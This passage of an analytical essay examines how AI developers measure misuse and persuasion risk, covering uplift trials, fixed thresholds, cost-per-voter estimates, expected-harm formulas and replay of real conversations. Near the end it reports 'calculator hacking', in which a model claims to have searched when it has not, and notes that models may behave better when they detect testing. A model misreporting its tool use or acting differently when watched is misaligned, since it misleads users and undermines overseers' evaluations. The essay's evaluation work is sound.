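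Only the radiological domain met the rule, and the gains there were clearest in the technical quality of plans that people created with AI. The model gave some operational help to people revising chemical plans, but not enough to meet the rule. Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift for biological or nuclear plans, and in at least one domain the two kinds of uplift went in opposite directions. Amazon then trained the model on adversarial examples and strengthened its content filters, and in a second round of testing the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

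A fixed rule like this makes it harder for a company to explain away an inconvenient result. But requiring a gain of 10% of the scale is a poor test for unlikely catastrophes. Technical experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Even if plans written without AI had scored zero, the gain would have been only 2.6 points. The same experts put the chance of delivering the weapon at 7%, so the gain there couldn't have reached 10 points either. The biological plans could still have qualified through the accuracy of a particular step or through the operational experts' ratings, which were much higher. A rule that also considered ratios could catch a model that raised the chance of mass casualties from 0.5% to 2.5%.

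In the test of revised plans, participants had four extra hours to work on their plans, but no group spent those hours revising without AI. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra time, or from looking at the plan again on another day. This would make revisionist uplift look larger than it is, although a model also has to provide generative uplift to meet the rule.

### Past attacks as a yardstick

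Amazon also requires evidence that a model makes success reasonably likely. Gupta and colleagues used the success rates of real plots as minimums, so a model met this requirement if experts thought the AI-assisted plans were more likely to succeed than past plots had been.

Three of the 42 radiological plots in the historical database (7%) ended in the use of a radiological agent, and the researchers used that rate as the minimum for delivery. None caused 100 casualties, but one caused 50, so they set the minimum for mass casualties at 2%. Experts gave the AI-assisted radiological plans a 23% chance of delivery and a 21% chance of mass casualties, well above both minimums. For nuclear plans, the researchers used 23 known thefts or transfers of dangerous material. Authorities recovered the material in 19 of them, which suggested a success rate of about 17%. The nuclear plans scored 8%, below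 that rate.

Biological plans fell below both minimums, while chemical plans exceeded only the one for casualties. The chemical minimum for delivery was 55%, because people who plotted real chemical attacks had often managed to use some chemical agent. A 20% chance of delivery would therefore meet the radiological minimum but not the chemical one, even if the two attacks would hurt the same number of people.

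These minimums are also based on very few cases. With one more successful radiological attack, the minimum for delivery would have been almost 10%. None of the 89 biological plots caused 100 casualties, so the researchers used the four that caused at least ten to set a minimum of 4%.

Historical rates make the rule somewhat more realistic, since the real plotters had to find materials, avoid the police and keep going without a facilitator. But the rates apply to people who had already formed a plot, so they can't be used to estimate how many more people might start one if AI made it look feasible. The other side of the comparison is less realistic because it relies on ratings of plans nobody carried out. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are "necessarily projective rather than empirically grounded", and see no ethical way around this.

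This criterion also considers only the AI-assisted plans, so the model would still meet it if people could write equally promising plans without AI. It therefore makes sense only in combination with the test for material uplift, and Amazon counts a threshold as exceeded only if a model meets all its criteria. The model easily met two of the others. In every domain, at least 19% of the AI-assisted plans received ratings equivalent to expert instruction (the minimum was 10%), and at least 96% involved technical instructions from the model (the minimum was 70%).

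### When a company can't rule out a danger

Other developers have based decisions on much smaller trials. Gupta and colleagues list several:

| Developer and year | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | At most mild uplift from GPT-4, not significant after correction |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | No significant uplift from Claude 3 |
| Anthropic, 2025 (laboratory work) | 8 | No evidence of uplift |
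| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per condition | 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |

The 2.53 figure is hard to interpret without the scores behind it, and with so few people, one unusual participant can change it noticeably. For example, if ten people in a comparison group averaged 20 points and the AI group averaged 50, the ratio would be 2.5, but it would fall to about 2.1 if one of those ten had scored 60 instead of 20.

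Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for CBRN weapons. This reverses the burden of proof in Amazon's rule. A small, noisy trial will usually lead to release if a company has to find statistically significant uplift before it acts, but will lead to safeguards if the company has to rule uplift out.

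The independent laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would count as finding no uplift under a rule like Amazon's, but a company that had to rule out a doubling of novices' success rate could not have done so with its results.

Ruling out a danger gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong overall argument for safety, and its current policy doesn't specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument. This flexibility would let an assessor ignore an arbitrary cut-off like 10% of a scale, but it also gives outsiders less to check.

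OpenAI used the same reasoning for cyberattacks. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It cited internal evaluations and expert assessments, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. A model can qualify as Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention", so a trial of how much Astra helps people would not have settled whether it qualified.

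Biology tests are also moving away from human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new ones from the safety document OpenAI published with its November 2026 models. In one, the model has to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments, and in another it has to invent methods for computational biology. In a third, it runs a simulated laboratory project that would take several weeks, without human guidance. The simulation assumes an advanced and well-equipped facility, which few terrorists would have, and OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be worrying.

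A fourth test did involve people. Two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards to look for dangerous new ideas. They kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate a non-specialist in early planning. They concluded that the model was weak at inventing novel threats. None of the four tests compares people who have AI with people who don't, so they avoid the problem of bored or hesitant participants but don't show how much a real user would gain.

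### Testing for maximum ability

OpenAI tries to measure the most capability an attacker could get out of a model. It tests with the most powerful settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to let people download the model, the tests should also account for attackers training it further. OpenAI treats even these results as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

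Google DeepMind similarly argues for caution because other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing them. Underestimating a model can also be harder to correct than overestimating it, because a company can relax its safeguards later but can't take back a downloadable model after releasing it.

The objection to forced-engagement tests is that they may describe a situation few users are ever in. According to Gupta and colleagues, NIST, the American standards agency, argues in its guidance that evaluations should imitate the expected context of use. Excessive caution also does harm, since safeguards against attackers can block vaccine researchers and people who defend computer networks.

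For biology and cyberattacks, the case for testing maximum ability seems stronger. Determined attackers can find better prompts, pay for more computing or look for a model without safeguards, and only a few of them have to succeed. But this reasoning applies to the user as well as the model, so giving the best version of a model to hourly-paid novices doesn't measure the most that anyone could do with it.

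In a persuasion trial, the same reasoning justifies testing the strongest chatbot with the best possible instructions, since a campaign can choose both. But a campaign can't control how long people stay in the conversation, so the reasoning doesn't extend to treating a paid audience's response as the public's.

### Where realistic use enters the rules

Google DeepMind considers realistic use most explicitly, but mainly at a late stage. It first assesses whether a model without safeguards has reached a threshold. If so, it estimates the risk that remains after adding safeguards. This estimate can consider how widely Google DeepMind will release the model, what rival models can do and how often people have attempted similar misuse. If the model hasn't reached a threshold, Google DeepMind treats the risk as acceptable without making this estimate.

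This order works reasonably well for attackers, since someone who gains nothing from a model is no more dangerous with it. It works less well for persuasion, where a weak effect can matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one chatbot changes the minds of 10% of its 100,000 users and another changes the minds of 0.5% of its 100 million users. The first changes 10,000 minds and the second 500,000, but only the first seems able to "substantially" change beliefs. An assessor could count users at the first stage because the threshold refers to "expected harm", but the framework mentions the scale of release only at the second.

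Once a model reaches the first weapons threshold, Anthropic asks its developer to show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using it. This claim concerns risk as well as ability, so it depends on how many people would try to cause such harm and how well the safeguards would stop them. Anthropic doesn't put a number on "significantly".

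Companies rely on observed use most directly when they are the users. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research applies when a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially. The company says it can learn from its own progress because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into such research than it does. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI also depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what it can access.

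No company can observe terrorists this way, but AI companies have records of how ordinary people use their chatbots, which could help them assess persuasion. Outsiders would still have to trust the companies' interpretation of those records. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the framework's current version, criticizes it for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

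## From effect size to estimated risk

A threshold based on expected harm, like Google DeepMind's, requires someone to convert a study's effect into an estimate of the harm that would follow. For persuasion, the calculation multiplies four terms:

Opinions changed = people reached × take-up × effect at the natural dose × persistence

People reached are all those who get the chance to have the conversation, for example by seeing an advertisement for it. Take-up is the share of them who have it. The effect at the natural dose is the average shift among those who have the conversation and can stop whenever they like. Persistence is the fraction of that shift left when it matters, such as on election day. A paid trial gives only a rough idea of the effect at the natural dose.

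The calculation for misuse has three terms:

Expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply this to each type of attack, with and without AI, and add up the differences. AI could increase any of the terms by encouraging more people to try, helping more of them succeed, or making a successful attack worse. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that AI-assisted planning will probably increase both the number of attempts at catastrophic terrorism and the share that succeed, and calls greater severity a "realistic possibility". If attempts and the success rate each rose by half, expected harm would be 2.25 times as high. A trial with a fixed group of participants could detect only the change in the success rate.

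### The price of a persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* made an early attempt to apply the first formula to real data. In its first experiment, a chatbot conversation and a video each raised support for in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained a month later. The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta to see how many people would talk to the chatbot outside a survey.

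One advertisement offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.88%) wrote at least two statements. Of the people who opened the chat, 59% wrote nothing, despite the payment. If the advertisement reached 130 million American adults and worked equally well, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 changed minds (130 million × 0.88% × 13 points × 38% persistence).

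The researchers estimated the cost of persuading one voter by dividing the cost of a conversation by the 5-point effect. The paid advertisement cost $2.64 per conversation, counting anyone who wrote at least one statement, or $53 per voter persuaded. A separate unpaid advertisement reached 14,523 accounts and produced 55 conversations at $3.68 each, or $74 per voter. Recruiting people through the survey site Prolific cost $2.39 per conversation, or $48 per voter.

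For comparison, the researchers estimated the cost of persuading voters with unskippable video ads priced at 5 cents per view. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners for a deflator, the share of the video's survey effect that would remain in a real campaign. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest, which reduced the video's effect to 0.05 points and gave a cost of $100 per voter persuaded. They applied no deflator to the chatbot, and acknowledge that this may overstate how well the chatbot would work.

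Those choices determine which method looks cheaper:

| Video deflator | Chatbot deflator | Cost per voter, video | Cost per voter, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% | None | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| 1% | 1% | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |

Even if the chatbot keeps its full survey effect, the video is cheaper with any video deflator above about 2%, and much cheaper with the experts' median deflator. If both methods have the same deflator, the video is 48 to 74 times cheaper, because the survey effects are equal and a view costs far less than a conversation.

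Using the same deflator may discount the chatbot's effect too much. The experts were thinking of a video that plays while people wait to watch something else, whereas someone who types two replies must be paying some attention. But the researchers found, from reading transcripts, that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people recruited through Meta. The chatbot's effect therefore needs some deflator, but nobody has measured how large it should be.

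The calculation also counts any fading on the first day twice. The experts estimated how much of the immediate effect would remain after one day, but the researchers applied that estimate to the effect after a month. In the paper's tables, the one-month effect on the tuition question is about 7 points. Using 7 instead of 5 would lower every cost by more than a quarter, but wouldn't change the comparison. "Cost per vote" is also a generous description, because the experiment measured agreement with a policy, and people can change their minds about tuition and still vote for the same candidate.

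*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the version later published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives nearly the same costs, $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. Newer models do better relative to advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that their effect was 1.5 times that of a video when the issue was immigration and 2.3 times when it was the minimum wage. If chatbots' effect were 2.3 times as large, the cost range of $340 to $530 would fall to about $150 to $230, still more than 20 times the cost of the video.

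Some of this apparent progress may not come from the models. On immigration, chatbots moved opinion by 20.3 points in both the newer study and the second experiment of the older one. Their lead over the video grew because the video's effect fell from 19.1 points to 13.5.

### Take-up among attackers

The take-up that matters for misuse is the share of attackers who use AI. Suppose that everyone who attempts an attack has the same chance of success without AI, *p*. A share *u* of them use AI, which multiplies their chance by *r*. The average chance is then (1 − *u*)*p* + *urp*, and dividing by *p* gives the ratio between the success rates with and without AI:

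Population ratio = 1 + *u*(*r* − 1)

Zhang and colleagues reported an uplift of 4.16 for biology novices. With that value for *r*, the ratio reaches 2 when *u* is about 0.32, so the model crosses a threshold set at a doubling of the success rate once about a third of attackers use AI. The required share is 61% at the lower end of the study's confidence interval (2.63) and 17% at the upper end (6.87).

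A doubling is a realistic threshold. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic set a threshold of 2 in advance for its trials with experts. The measured uplift was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. If *r* is below 2, the average can't double even if every attacker uses AI.

Take-up among attackers could be very high, since they have a strong reason to use anything that works. If nine in ten use AI, an uplift of 4.16 among users gives a population ratio of 3.84, so ignoring take-up would change the estimate little. In persuasion, by contrast, take-up below 1% removes almost all of the effect.

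The assumption of equal baselines matters more. If some attackers are more capable than others, *u* has to be AI users' share of the successes that would have occurred without AI, rather than their share of attackers. The ratio is 2.58 if AI users are a tenth of attackers but would have achieved half of those successes, and 1.16 if they are half of attackers but would have achieved only a twentieth.

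The formula also leaves out people who attempt an attack only because AI exists. At 20% take-up, an uplift of 4.16 gives a ratio of 1.63. If AI also increased the number of attackers by 9%, and the newcomers did as well as existing users, there would be twice as many successes as without AI. If the newcomers were less capable and succeeded only as often as attackers without AI, the number of attackers would have to increase by 37% to reach that total.

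### From test answers to attacks

The break-even of 32% also depends on applying 4.16 to attacks, although that figure comes from answers to test questions. Using 3.5 instead, the approximate ratio of the two groups' accuracy, raises the break-even to 40%.

An attack requires several steps, and AI can greatly raise the success rate only at steps people usually fail. If 5% of attackers could work out a necessary piece of biology without AI and 17.5% could with it, their chance of completing the whole attack would also be 3.5 times as high, though it might still be tiny. But if half of them could already work it out, even perfect advice could only double their chance. AI may therefore improve success on hard test questions by a larger ratio than it could on the real task.

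Anterola and colleagues find that AI helps most with biological information, but that the measured uplift across the whole process remains low and uncertain. They warn against being too reassured by this, because laboratory automation and AI design tools are weakening the physical barriers. An attacker may also have several ways to complete a step, so a calculation based on only one will understate the chance of success.

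The consequences of a gain in knowledge also depend on who receives it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors mainly get information and troubleshooting help, while organised groups can combine that help with skills and equipment they already have. It recommends measuring uplift separately for each kind of user. States may gain least in relative terms because they are already highly capable, but a modest gain for them could have larger consequences.

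Forecasters have tried to connect laboratory results directly to risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. They also asked how likely people were to cause, deliberately or accidentally, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 0.7% when forecasters imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it.

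A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore raised estimated risk by a factor of about 2.3. The formula above gives this result if people like the trial's participants accounted for a third of the original risk. That share seems plausible, since the forecast included accidents at professional laboratories, which novices' skills would hardly affect.

Test results may have influenced an earlier group of forecasters more. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert also started at 0.3% a year, for a human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The two surveys asked different questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But specialists seem to expect too much of novices in the laboratory. The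 median virologist in Parry and colleagues' survey predicted that 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did.

### Models that estimate expected harm

A few researchers have built models that estimate total harm from capability results. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that enables an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

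A trial can come close to measuring the first of those inputs. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the success rate on the core tasks was 1.4 points lower with AI (margin of error roughly 8 points). This suggests that mid-2025 models did not produce a 10-point gain within eight weeks, though the trial's tasks were only a partial substitute for making influenza.

The estimate depends just as much on the other inputs. An increase of 0.85 percentage points adds 12,000 expected deaths only if the average epidemic kills about 1.4 million people. If it killed a tenth as many, the estimate would fall to 1,200, even though the AI's capabilities were the same. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the GovAI report arrived at similar medians, but all their forecasts were highly uncertain.

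Anterola and colleagues decline to give a numerical risk estimate for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can compare a model's predictions with real outcomes, and in their view no existing test covers the whole process well enough to replace that comparison. Expert estimates can still help people choose between precautions, but agreement among experts does not show that the estimates are right.

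They do estimate the harm from cyberattacks, which have much better records. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that making a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview publicly available would add about $68 billion a year. Almost three-quarters of this comes from common crimes such as phishing, which need little skill.

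They then multiply the harm by a number that depends on how the company releases the model. The number is 1 for public access and lower for restricted access, and it can be above 1 for a downloadable model because users can remove its safeguards. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access would give them.

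These figures come from values the researchers chose for illustration, including the number of attacks, the success rates and the effect of each type of release. The $68 billion estimate also excludes AI's benefits to defenders. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to about $31 billion. Anterola and colleagues are confident only that the harm from public access would exceed $1 billion. That leaves a wide margin for error, but its size depends on their assumptions.

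Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, started from benchmark scores instead. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack using the number of attackers, each attacker's attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these factors would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular hacking tasks. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts.

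In seven of the nine scenarios, access to the best AI of the time increased expected losses. No single factor consistently explained the increase. Murray and colleagues distinguish "efficacy uplift", a higher chance of success, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks. In some scenarios, AI increased harm largely through volume uplift. They publish their numbers so that other experts can dispute them, and advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

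Most of these models use expert judgement to estimate how many people would try. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests linking this number to an AI's effect by estimating how long it would take to cause harm and how many novices would be willing to spend that long. If 100 people would spend a month on an attack but only 10 would spend a year, an AI that cut the work from a year to a month would increase the number who finish from 10 to 100. A trial that paid everyone to stay for the full year might find no difference in how many finished.

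The same approach can estimate the value of safeguards. If getting around them added five months to the work, some of those 100 people would give up.

### How errors multiply

Each term in these formulas is uncertain, and multiplying them makes the result more uncertain. Suppose an assessor estimates four terms, and each estimate could be three times too high or too low. If all four errors pushed the result in the same direction, it would be wrong by a factor of 81. Independent errors partly cancel out, so a more typical range is a factor of 9 either way (3 raised to the square root of 4), which still makes the top of the range 81 times the bottom.

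The errors may be correlated, because an expert who thinks AI will attract many new attackers may also expect those attackers to succeed often. Murray and colleagues allow for this by simulating thousands of possible outcomes and using one expert's estimates for all the terms in each simulation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method, which produces a range of possible risks rather than a single figure.

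The average of such a range can be much higher than its middle. If the factor of 9 in the example above covers 90% of the possibilities and the distribution is lognormal, a common skewed shape, expected harm is about 2.4 times the best guess. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates were so skewed that their average lay above the middle half of the distribution. Whether expected harm crosses a threshold may therefore depend largely on how much weight an assessor gives to a few extreme estimates.

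Who makes the estimates can matter even more. For the same ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The two groups gave similar probabilities of success, but the simulated experts gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers.

Forecasts of rare disasters vary even more widely. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the answers on outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Forecasters agreed more closely after they saw the trial's results and each other's answers. The results gave them a good reason to revise their views, but reading other people's forecasts can produce agreement without improving accuracy.

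Comparisons are often more reliable than totals because shared errors cancel out. The claim that a video costs much less than a chatbot conversation doesn't depend on whether both had a lasting effect of 5 points or 7. Similarly, someone can estimate whether AI doubles the success rate of an attack without knowing how many people the attack would kill, but a limit on expected deaths requires an estimate of every factor, including the death toll.

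### The debate over scaling

Because the deflators are so uncertain, an assessor might prefer to use effects from forced engagement without adjusting them. The usual argument for this is that low take-up may not last. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* predicts that cheap, customisable chatbots will become part of campaigns' core infrastructure. Campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 election cycle, so they have plenty of money to shift to chatbots if chatbots start to work better.

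A company that already runs a popular chatbot may not need to buy an audience. In the cost-per-vote exercise, the computing for a conversation cost 5 cents, the same as a view of the video. With a deflator of 14%, a persuader who paid nothing for recruitment could change a mind for about $7, the same as with the video. This estimate leaves out the users a company might lose by pushing its opinions on them.

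Take-up may grow, which is a good reason to estimate future as well as current take-up, but not to assume 100%. Even if the take-up of 0.88% grew tenfold, more than nine in ten people would still ignore the invitation. Take-up could be much higher for a chatbot that people already ask for voting advice, and an assessor should use a different figure there.

Most AI tools for biological design are open-source and lack safeguards, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a risk estimate for a downloadable model should cover the years in which people might use it and the improvements they might make. For misuse, this supports assuming that nearly all capable attackers will eventually have the model. Permanent access matters less for persuasion, because a campaign that keeps the model forever may still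 struggle to get voters to talk to it.

The argument from self-selection is stronger, since the people who matter for misuse have already chosen to attack. But it settles only one part of the risk estimate. The assessor must also consider whether success in a test would carry over to an attack, and how many people would try. Transformer notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 biology and biomedical PhDs a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Lack of ability is evidently not the only thing holding people back, so even a large uplift may produce little expected harm if very few people attempt an attack.

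A low number of attempts provides much less reassurance if a single success could kill a million people.

Using the unscaled effect is equivalent to choosing a deflator of 100%, but none of the 12 experts thought the video would keep more than 60% of its effect. Some people may still distrust scaling, because the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 60% and a company could pick whichever deflator gives the answer it wants.

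The case for scaling is therefore strong for persuasion, even though the evidence for any particular deflator is poor. But someone who sees only the final estimate can't tell whether it is low because the model is weak or because the guess about how people will behave was optimistic.

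## Proposals for matching evaluations to real use

Assessors would have to guess less if studies measured how often people encounter a harmful output and reported that separately from its effect on them. Velez and colleagues recommend this for studies of persuasion. Their covert chatbot brought up universal basic income (UBI) in only about 3.4% of conversations. A study that paid people to discuss UBI could not have measured that rate.

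Google DeepMind's manipulation evaluation already counts manipulative techniques separately from changes of mind. The frequency of these techniques did not consistently predict their success, so evaluators need to measure both. Akbulut and colleagues point out that if the two were closely linked, a company could estimate a model's impact before release by counting techniques alone, which is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. The counts also came from conversations with paid participants, so measuring how often a model manipulates people in ordinary use still requires ordinary conversations.

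### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can make tests resemble real use by reusing conversations that people have already had. They keep the start of a conversation, discard the old model's next reply, and have a new model write one instead. Repeating this many times lets them estimate, before anyone uses the new model, how often it would behave in a particular way.

Velez and colleagues tried replaying earlier conversations while writing their chatbot's hidden instruction. On 100 openings from participants' earlier conversations, the chatbot raised UBI 30% of the time when told to support it and 23% when told to oppose it, about seven to nine times the 3.4% seen in live use. One likely reason is that participants had been paid for tasks such as researching economic data, so their earlier conversations gave the chatbot more chances to raise UBI than the ones they later chose to have.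 If so, forced engagement in the earlier conversations inflated the replay's rates. Replay was better at predicting which participants would hear most about UBI than how often the chatbot would raise it.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test at OpenAI, which used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about using a tool. For one model, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at what it did after release.

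When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. It was worse at predicting exact rates, and for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

Replay's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

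Replay also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, which matters because a model might behave better during a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

These tests covered disallowed content and misaligned behaviour rather than political persuasion, though OpenAI says the technique could simulate any property of a deployed model. Replay could therefore estimate how often a new chatbot would argue for a political position. But replay produces only one reply, so it can't show whether the user would change their mind, argue back or close the window.

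Replay is less useful for attacks because they are rare. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Attackers can also keep their conversations out of the sample, since OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data. It also excluded business accounts and its coding agent, Codex.

Coding agent sessions are harder to replay than chats because the agent's actions depend on files and servers outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate how those outside systems respond, using about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's own staff. At first, an AI judge mistook the imitation for the real session only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose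 to 49.5%, close to chance. Replay therefore looks feasible for agents, but it requires much more engineering and access than it does for chats.

### Setting take-up and dose from logs

Company logs can also supply the take-up and dose figures needed to calculate risk. Anthropic's election figures show that a company can publish usage rates without revealing individual conversations, but companies would need to publish the share of people who have at least one conversation on a topic, not just the share of conversations. It would also help to know how long those conversations last and how many people come back for another.

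Evaluators could then match their trials to these figures. If the typical voluntary conversation about politics lasted two turns, a persuasion trial could stop some conversations after two turns instead of letting them all run to seven. This would take almost no extra work once a company had published the data.

Researchers have already linked chat logs to individual participants. For the 28-day study in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, OpenAI gave researchers access to conversation data, which they could compare with changes in 981 people's preferences. A similar study could survey consenting users about their political views every few weeks without telling them what to discuss. It would show who has political conversations and how long they last. To measure how those conversations affect people's views, researchers would also need to vary the chatbot's behaviour at random.

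Companies can also search their logs for problems. OpenAI uses AI to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and found that these were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. This approach might find clumsy persuasion but would probably miss successful persuasion, since a user who is persuaded without noticing has no reason to be upset.

### Letting participants choose

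A free-choice arm shows how many participants would engage and, if there are enough participants, how the effect differs between those who would and those who wouldn't. The emotional support experiments used a related design. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one for five minutes. Only people who had preferred the AI rated its support as better than a human's. If the researchers had ignored preferences, they would have seen only the average across both groups.

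Participants had to talk to either the AI or a human, so these experiments don't show how many would have preferred no conversation. Talking to the AI also made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had originally wanted a human. Use can therefore rise as people gain experience with the AI, so this year's logs may understate next year's use.

People may also choose differently once they have tried the options. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. A persuasion trial could do the same with a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one. This would test whether strong persuasion drives people away and add only a few minutes per participant.

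The main drawback of a choice arm is the number of participants it needs. In the example given earlier, estimating the effect on choosers precisely took 80,000 people per arm because only a tenth of them chose the treatment. If half did, 3,200 would be enough. Measuring take-up alone requires far fewer people. A sample of about 400 is enough to estimate a take-up of 10% to within three percentage points, so even a small trial could report it.

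A choice arm would reveal little about attackers, because a student's choice between a hacking exercise and another activity doesn't predict what a criminal would choose.

### Recording use and training some users

Biology and cyber trials can give a random half of participants access to AI and record how much they use it, as the eight-week laboratory trial did. Recording use is fairly cheap when the researchers provide the AI, because their own system can keep the records. It is harder to find out whether the comparison group is using AI at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests giving participants devices with monitoring software, which adds expense and intrudes on their privacy.

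Logs from inexperienced users won't show what a more skilled user could achieve. A trial could address this by training a random half of each group to use AI well. The untrained participants' results would give a more realistic estimate for beginners, and the trained participants' results would give a higher estimate, closer to the maximum. Some participants in both groups need the training because it may also teach some of the subject matter. Most of the specialists interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that a test of maximum capability should use people trained in AI or already familiar with it.

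None of the trials described so far randomized training in this way. The laboratory trial gave everyone the same four hours of training. The RAND cyber trial compared novices with technical users, which does not separate skill at using AI from knowledge of the subject. Even results from trained students would not set an upper limit, since a specialist might get much more from the same model.

Properly testing the effect of training some participants would also require a much larger trial. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing for the effect itself. The laboratory trial used roughly 20,000 hours of participants' time, so a version that tested training might need 80,000.

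Romero-Severson and colleagues propose cheaper uplift studies that describe in detail how AI changes the way people work, rather than aiming for statistical power. They argue that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But Amazon's decision rule and Anthropic's threshold of a twofold uplift do require one, and descriptions alone can't show whether a model meets that threshold. A small descriptive study seems more useful for deciding which tasks to test in a large trial.

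### Forecasts that field results can check

Nobody has checked which of the 12 experts was right about how much of a video's effect would remain in a real campaign. Researchers could ask experts for such estimates before every field experiment, register them publicly and score them afterwards. This takes very little work, and over several experiments it would show whose estimates to trust.

The UBI experiment shows how the scoring would work. The covert effect was about 9% of the effect of the overt conversation, and the upper end of its confidence interval was about 19%. A prediction of 14%, the experts' median for the video, would have been consistent with the result, while a prediction of 60%, their highest answer, would have been clearly wrong. Velez and colleagues badly overestimated exposure in their own experiment, so designing an experiment doesn't guarantee a good forecast of it.

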